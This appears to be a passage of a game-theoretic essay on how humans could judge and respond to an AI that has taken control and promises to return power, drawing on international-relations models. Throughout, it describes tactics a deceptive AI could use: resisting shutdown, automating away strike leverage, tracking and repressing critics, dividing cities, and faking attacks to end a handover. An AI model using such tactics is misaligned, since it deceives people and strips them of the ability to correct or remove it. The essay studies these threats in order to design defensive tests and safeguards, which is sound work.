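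If fear made half of all honest AIs refuse in the first year, a refusal would lower the observer's belief that the AI is honest to 12 percent instead of 3. People who treated every refusal as proof of deceit would then be wrong about one time in eight. A handover would also be weaker evidence of honesty, raising the belief to 71 percent instead of 82.

People could reduce the fear by offering assurances too. They might agree that several elected bodies must approve a shutdown, or promise to store a copy of the AI instead of deleting it. People would give up little by storing a copy, since it can do nothing until somebody runs it. But once the AI was off, it could not make them keep the copy, so people would now be the ones with the commitment problem. The AI could more easily rely on a rule requiring several approvals, but a deceptive AI could block a shutdown by winning over one of the bodies.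 A compulsory delay before any shutdown would be worse, because a deceptive AI could use that time to escape or attack.

As a compromise, the AI could first give people the means to shut down a large part of it. They could then seriously damage it but not destroy it, so the stakes might fall within the middle range of Kydd's model.

People should also ask the AI to state at the start which assurances would be enough. An honest AI has reason to name terms that people can meet and to go ahead once they do. A deceiver might name impossible terms or keep raising new objections. A new objection would be reasonable if, for instance, a group of people had meanwhile tried to bomb a data centre, but a series of objections without such a cause should count against the AI.

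### Who judges the conditions and what counts as failure

Some stages would have to depend on conditions, such as having enough trained operators to run the grid. If the AI decides when people have met these conditions, it can keep postponing the handover, as Britain did in Egypt. People should decide instead. A simple way to do this is to have each stage take effect on a fixed date unless an elected human body asks for more time. A deceptive AI could then delay only by openly breaking the agreement.

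Human judges pose risks too. They might know less than the AI about the condition of the grid, and accept control of it before anyone could run it safely. They might be officials to whom the AI had made private promises. If the agreement also placed conditions on people, such as not attacking data centres, an honest AI might fear that human judges would excuse every breach. Plain conditions would help with all of these problems. Both sides can see whether a local crew has run a power station for thirty days without the AI's help, but they could argue for years about whether society is ready.

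People should also decide before the first stage what will count as a failure. Yoder (2026) describes how a state with hostile aims tries to blame its bad behaviour on something that matters little to the other side. Nazi Germany claimed that its aggression was meant only to reunite ethnic Germans, and after the Second World War the Soviet Union blamed its actions in Eastern Europe on insecurity and temporary military needs. A controlling AI that missed a deadline could likewise blame a software fault or the safety of hospital patients, and people who badly wanted the promise to be true might accept one excuse after another.

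A fixed schedule may also make deceivers reveal themselves sooner. *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who gradually raise the stakes of their relationship. In the best equilibria, bad partners are quickly distinguished from good ones, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. This takes longer if the plan must meet a strict requirement that it survive renegotiation. A deceptive AI that could renegotiate the timetable after every stage might therefore go undetected for longer.

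An honest AI may break a strict definition by accident. Yoder also warns that a party with broadly compatible aims can look uncooperative for unrelated reasons. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Britain struggled to tell whether the United States, which kept its tariffs high, shared Britain's preference for an open world economy. A published definition also shows a deceiver exactly how much it can get away with.

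Setting smaller penalties for smaller failures would deal with part of this problem. *Putting Yourself Out There*, by Schram and Yoder, models a rising and a declining power and finds that war becomes avoidable if the declining side can respond in limited ways. The rising side can then show what it wants by holding back from small provocations. People could agree, for example, to disconnect one data centre if a stage is a month late, and to start a general revolt only if the AI refuses outright. If revolt were their only possible response, they would probably let small breaches pass, and a deceptive AI could exploit this by keeping every breach small. Limited responses are also risky, since the AI might retaliate or learn how people planned to resist.

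### Using returned powers against the AI's wishes

A restored legislature that passes only laws the AI likes may have no power. To find out, people have to use each returned power to do something the AI opposes. A council could refuse land for a new data centre, or a court could order the AI to release records it would rather keep secret.

Tests like these could make the early stages stronger evidence of honesty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people count each of the first three stages as complete only after the AI has obeyed an unwelcome decision, and that an honest AI gets through each stage 90 percent of the time and a deceiver 50 percent. Completing all three would then raise the observer's belief that the AI is honest from 20 percent to 59 percent, instead of to 23 percent.

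*Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) gives some theoretical support for testing an AI in this way. In its model, a declining state withdraws from a region, which removes the constraints on a rising state there. This tempts a hostile riser to act, so a riser's good behavior is stronger evidence that it isn't hostile. The declining state learns most if it withdraws early, while it is still strong. People under a controlling AI would never be strong, but their position would be best at the start. They could, for instance, leave a restored council without armed protection and see whether the AI overruled it.

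A patient deceiver would probably recognise the test and obey. It would have reason to disobey only if it would lose more by obeying than staying quiet was worth to it. In the invented example, staying quiet is worth 25 in the first year. If humans refused it land for one data centre, it would lose far less than that. Dismantling half of its robot factories under a court order might be a large enough loss.

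Testing an AI with decisions it opposes can also harm people, and an honest AI might object to one for good reasons, such as a risk to the water supply. If people made a decision only to annoy it, it might also see this as a sign that they would misuse their other powers. People should therefore choose decisions that they want for their own sake, let the AI argue against them in public, and see whether it obeys if it loses the argument.

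The shutdown mechanism needs the hardest test. Human engineers should choose the time without warning the AI, cut the power to a working data centre themselves, and confirm the result with their own meters. They could hardly rehearse a complete shutdown while hospitals still depended on the AI, so they would have to test one part at a time with backup supplies ready. A deceptive AI could let every partial test succeed because losing any single part for a day would do it little harm. If each part stayed off until people had tested the next one, the AI would give up more by pretending to cooperate, since it would have less computing power after every test.

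## Recognising consolidation and deciding how to respond

A deceptive AI that passes its early tests gains time. In the invented example, people's chance of resisting successfully falls from 40 to 15 percent over five years, and the AI could cause most of that drop through changes that look like ordinary government. People would have to notice those changes as they happened and decide whether to keep waiting.

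### What a deceiver could do with the time

The AI could start by replacing the people it still needs. It might record them at work, using the cameras in Lee's scenario, and train robots on the recordings. It would probably first automate the few jobs where a strike could halt everything, such as running power stations. Most people might therefore still have jobs but no longer be able to cause much disruption by striking. This would be a serious loss, because general strikes can disrupt a government more than demonstrations can, according to Chenoweth (2020), who argues in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* that recent protest movements have neglected strikes and relied too much on demonstrations.

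The number of critical sites that could run for a month without staff is a better sign of consolidation than employment figures. An honest AI might automate those sites too, because the work is dangerous or the country needs more electricity. But it would have little reason to remove the manual controls or let human crews lose their skills. People could test which sites still need staff by having them stay home on an agreed day, with hospitals on backup supplies, and seeing what stops.

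Robot guards deserve particular attention because an AI guarded only by robots would have no guards who could defect. Chenoweth explains that large nonviolent movements often win because people the ruler depends on stop cooperating, as Serbian security forces did in 2000 when they refused to shoot at demonstrators. According to Peace Science Digest, governments have recently become better at preventing such defections.

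The AI could disarm people without confiscating anything. It could send experienced units to build distant flood defences, or supply new weapons that worked only with its software. It could also put new data centres inside cities, where, as Goldstein points out, people might be unable to attack them without killing many civilians. These moves could be innocent, since fewer armed factions would mean fewer accidental wars. To test the AI's intentions, people could ask it to give up something of equal military value at the same time.

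Equal value is hard to define when humans and the AI have different things to lose. For wartime, Goldstein suggests adapting the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing "price lists" in advance, perhaps matching each human city to a cluster of computers. A similar list could set how many robot factories must close for each army unit that disbands. An AI that only wanted to prevent accidents should be willing to negotiate such a list.

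The promise could also help the AI identify its opponents, because critics would have a reason to come forward. They might sign petitions, stand for the new councils and complain when stages of the handover ran late, and an AI that ran the networks could record all of this. Human governments already monitor and intimidate critics abroad, and ECNL's *How AI is powering transnational repression* (2026) describes how AI has increased the scale and sophistication of these efforts. In Granovetter's threshold model, dissuading a few people can stop a revolt, so even a short list of names could help the AI prevent one.

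Even an honest AI would need to collect some information about people, to compile a voter roll and to look for bombers. Collecting information that neither purpose requires, such as the names of a voter's friends, would be more suspicious. People could offer to keep the roll themselves, on paper, and see whether the AI objected. They could also check whether those who signed a critical petition later lost jobs or disappeared more often than similar people who had not signed. A patient AI might pass this last check by leaving everyone on its list alone until year five.

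Dependence on an AI can grow without anyone planning it. Towns stop servicing their old generators, hospitals give up paper records, and eventually a city cannot get through a week without the AI. The number of days a city could manage without it is the sign to watch, though that number may fall simply because the AI's services are better. An AI that meant to hand over power should still be willing to provide manuals, spare parts and time for drills, since people would need all three afterwards. A refusal would be weaker evidence of deceit here than elsewhere, because even an AI with Heitzig and Potham's objective might not make people less dependent on it.

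The AI could also change the conditions for the next stage, much as British governments kept Egypt waiting until it was "stable". A requirement missing from the original agreement is a warning sign, although an epidemic might be a good reason to postpone an election. If the AI requested any delay, people could ask it to add no robots, factories or chips until the stage went ahead. An honest AI would usually lose little by agreeing, but a deceptive one would lose the growth it wanted the delay for.

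Accidental consolidation weakens people just as much as deliberate consolidation, although the difference matters for judging the AI's honesty. People should therefore object to a sharp fall in their ability to resist, even if they accept the explanation for it.

### How a promise can divide people

Researchers disagree about whether human rulers' promises of reform calm unrest. *Concessions and Protest Demobilization*, by De Vogel and Sun, presents a model in which such promises calm unrest by separating moderates from radicals. Moderates value the promise itself as a symbol, while radicals value only reforms that the ruler has carried out.

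Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes a protest of 100,000 people to stop a ruler from breaking the promise, and that 60,000 moderates and 60,000 radicals turn out. If half the moderates go home after hearing the promise, 90,000 people remain. The radicals can see that this is too few, so many of them leave too. The ruler can then break the promise, although most of the protesters never believed it. De Vogel and Sun illustrate this with Morocco's February 20 movement. They add that concessions work less well as moderates lose trust in the ruler.

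A promise may placate moderates even if they don't trust the ruler. *Buying Time* examines temporary concessions, in which a government withdraws an unpopular policy and brings it back later. Using cases of subsidy reform in Jordan and Egypt and a national survey experiment, the paper finds that such concessions defuse unrest even when citizens doubt that they will last. Once the protest loses momentum, it makes sense for each person to go home.

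*State Concessions and Protest Mobilization in Authoritarian Regimes* (Leuschner and Hellmeier, 2023) provides the main evidence on the other side. It estimates that in 18 autocracies between 1991 and 2012, the number of protests rose by 40 percent in the week after a government made a concession. Protesters may take a concession as a sign of weakness and ask for more. They may also keep going because they expect the government to break its word, and because restarting a protest is harder than continuing one. In Hong Kong in 2019, protests continued after the government withdrew a bill allowing extradition to mainland China, partly because activists feared the bill would return. By then they had added other demands, including popular elections.

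Rulers tend to make concessions to protests that are already growing, which could explain part of the 40 percent. Leuschner and Hellmeier reduce this problem by following events within each episode of protest, but probably do not remove it. Their estimate also covers only the short term, so protests could grow for a week and still fade before the ruler breaks the promise. A controlling AI that offered self-rule might likewise face a bolder public at first but a much quieter one two years later.

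A ruler can also divide people by treating them differently. Lust-Okar's *Structures of Contestation* (2009) describes how authoritarian rulers let some opposition groups take part in politics and keep others out. *Come Work for Me Instead*, a Political Science Now summary of research by Leonardo Arriola, Jed DeVaro and Anne Meng, reports that presidents who bring opposition candidates into their governments benefit mainly because the remaining opposition is more divided, and not necessarily because they gain the candidates' voters. An AI could divide people in a similar way by restoring one city's council a year before its neighbour's.

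Such differences could do the most damage when the cities need to act together. *Divided opposition* argues that unequal money, organisation and leadership make opposition parties distrust each other, and that protests and elections then divide them further. If the AI missed an important deadline, the favoured city might want to wait while its neighbour wanted to act. The cities could prepare by publishing every offer they received and agreeing in advance which breaches would end their cooperation. Moderates and radicals could make the same agreement, so that the moderates would have a definite point at which to stop waiting.

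### When accepting is the better bet

People could judge the AI to be probably lying and still do best by accepting its promise. To see why, let self-rule be worth 100 to people and permanent rule by the AI be worth 0. All the numbers are again illustrations. Resisting now succeeds 40 percent of the time, so it is worth 40. If people accept, they get 100 if the AI keeps its promise, and if it does not, they can still resist with a 15 percent chance of success. If k is the probability that the AI will keep its promise, accepting is better when

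100k + 15(1 − k) > 40

This is true if k is above 25/85, or about 29 percent. The observer's belief is below that threshold at the start (20 percent) and after three completed stages (23 percent), but above it after the fourth (84 percent). These figures measure only present honesty, so k could be lower than they are.

The threshold also changes as people wait. If their chance of success drops by five percentage points a year, it will be 20 percent after four years and 15 percent a year later. Accepting for the final year is then better as long as k is above about 6 percent. People who would have been right to fight in year one could be right to keep waiting in year four because they have so little left to lose by it, even if their beliefs have hardly changed and they still think the AI is probably lying.

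A weak population could be in this position from the start. If resistance would succeed 5 percent of the time now and 2 percent later, accepting is better once k is above about 3 percent. People could then sensibly accept a promise they thought was 95 percent likely to be false. Some of the doubting citizens in *Buying Time* may have reasoned similarly.

Fear of what would follow a failed revolt also lowers the threshold. Suppose that people who resist and lose end up 50 worse off than if they had submitted. Resisting now is worth

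0.40 × 100 − 0.60 × 50 = 10

Resisting in year five would be worth −27.5, so people would not try it. Accepting is then worth 100 × k, which is more than resisting now is worth if k is above 10 percent. The observer who puts k at 20 percent, and who should have resisted in the first case, should accept in this one.

However, the AI can make the same calculation. If it sees that people would not resist after a breach, breaking its promise is worth 100 to it instead of 85. The fear that makes people more willing to accept the promise also gives the AI more reason to break it, so people may have to lower their estimate of k.

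All of this depends on how likely resistance is to succeed, which nobody could measure well. Chenoweth counts 565 campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019 and aimed to remove a government or win independence. About 51 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Since 2010 the rates have been below 34 percent for nonviolent campaigns and about 8 percent for violent ones. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the effect of mass mobilisation on transitions to democracy varied markedly between 1900 and 2019. Success rates that vary this much among revolts against human governments are a poor guide to a revolt against an AI.

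Goldstein expects people to overestimate their chances, because many will assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools. If the true chances in the example were half as high, at 20 and 7.5 percent, the threshold would fall from 29 percent to about 14 percent, and the observer should accept. People who had just lost control to an AI might instead underestimate their chances, especially since the AI would have reason to exaggerate its strength.

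### Cooperating while staying able to resist

People could also cooperate conditionally instead of revolting or standing down. They would keep working and refrain from attacking as long as the AI kept to the schedule, but would retain their weapons, their access to data centres and a means of communication that did not depend on the AI. Suppose this kept their chance of success at 35 percent. The table compares the choices for an observer who thinks the AI has a 20 percent chance of keeping its promise.

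| Choice (all figures illustrative) | Value if failed resistance has no extra cost | Value if failed resistance costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Resist now | 40 | 10 |
| Accept and stand down | 32 | 20 |
| Cooperate conditionally | 48 | 22 |

Conditional cooperation is best in both columns, though only narrowly in the second. Its main advantage, which the table leaves out, is that it gives the AI a reason to keep its promise, because the AI does better by doing so as long as resistance has more than a 30 percent chance of success. If this incentive persuaded even a quarter of the deceivers to return power, the probability of a kept promise would rise from 20 to 40 percent, and conditional cooperation would be worth 61 in the first column and about 42 in the second.

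Leuschner and Hellmeier think it is hard to restart a protest that has faded, so staying able to resist would take work. But a quiet period can also help the opposition. Chenoweth suggests that the COVID-19 pandemic, which forced protesters off the streets in early 2020, may have helped some movements by turning their attention back to planning, local organising and building relationships. People waiting for the next stage could similarly train crews, rehearse strikes and stockpile food.

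This approach works only if power shifts slowly enough for people to respond. Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who points out that a rapid shift leaves the declining side less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach an accommodation. If the AI could cut people's chance of success from 35 to 15 percent in a week, they might not notice until it was too late. Their real choice would then be between resisting now and accepting.

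### Would it provoke the AI or spoil an honest handover?

Armed people who say they will fight if the AI breaks its promise might prompt it to attack first. Goldstein notes that a rising power may attack first if it expects a preventive attack. A deceptive AI gains by waiting, so it would usually have less reason to attack than an honest AI that was about to give up its protection.

Suppose an early attack by the AI would cut people's chance of winning to 30 percent. If failed resistance does no extra harm, conditional cooperation is still better than resisting now unless the risk of provoking such an attack is above about 44 percent. The objection is much stronger if failed resistance does extra harm valued at 50. People would then do better to give in to an early attack than to fight it, and accepting and standing down is the better choice if the risk of provocation is above about 9 percent.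 That threshold rises to about 52 percent if conditional cooperation persuades a quarter of deceivers to keep their word. People could also reduce the risk by keeping only what they already held and not acquiring new weapons.

Resistance could also wreck a handover that the AI meant to complete. The calculation already includes this loss, because people who revolt at once give up the 20 percent chance that the AI would have kept its promise. But the form of resistance probably matters too. *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes*, a policy brief by Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), reports that nonviolent mass movements are linked especially to changes in which rulers themselves make a country more democratic. Violent movements more often come before changes that don't make it more democratic, such as self-coups, in which sitting leaders seize extra powers. This does not prove that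 violence causes the worse outcomes, since brutal rulers may be more likely to face violent opponents.

If the pattern applied to an AI at all, it would be a reason to respond to late-stage consolidation with a labour strike rather than a bomb. A deceptive AI might therefore want people to use bombs. Chenoweth describes governments that infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before they have broad support. A controlling AI could do the same, or it could fake an attack and blame that attack for the end of the handover. If people agreed in advance on who may order an attack, they could more easily recognise one that was provoked or faked.

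An AI powerful enough to rule might still have reason to deceive people. Rulers who have already taken power by force often make promises. Political Violence at a Glance's *Popular Mobilization Makes Democracy More Likely After a Coup* explains that new rulers may promise elections after a coup because their enemies are hard to identify and harsh repression can backfire. Similarly, an AI that was certain to win might prefer lying to fighting a war that would destroy even 2 percent of its factories. If people could not harm it at all, though, resistance would be pointless and they should accept the promise even if they did not believe it.

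People could learn something about the AI's strength by offering to cooperate only if human guards stayed at a third of the data centres. An AI that people could not hurt would lose very little by agreeing. It might have an innocent reason to refuse, such as the risk that a nervous guard would cut off a hospital's power by mistake, but people could remove that risk by giving the hospital its own supply. If the AI still insisted that the guards leave, they could probably do it real harm.
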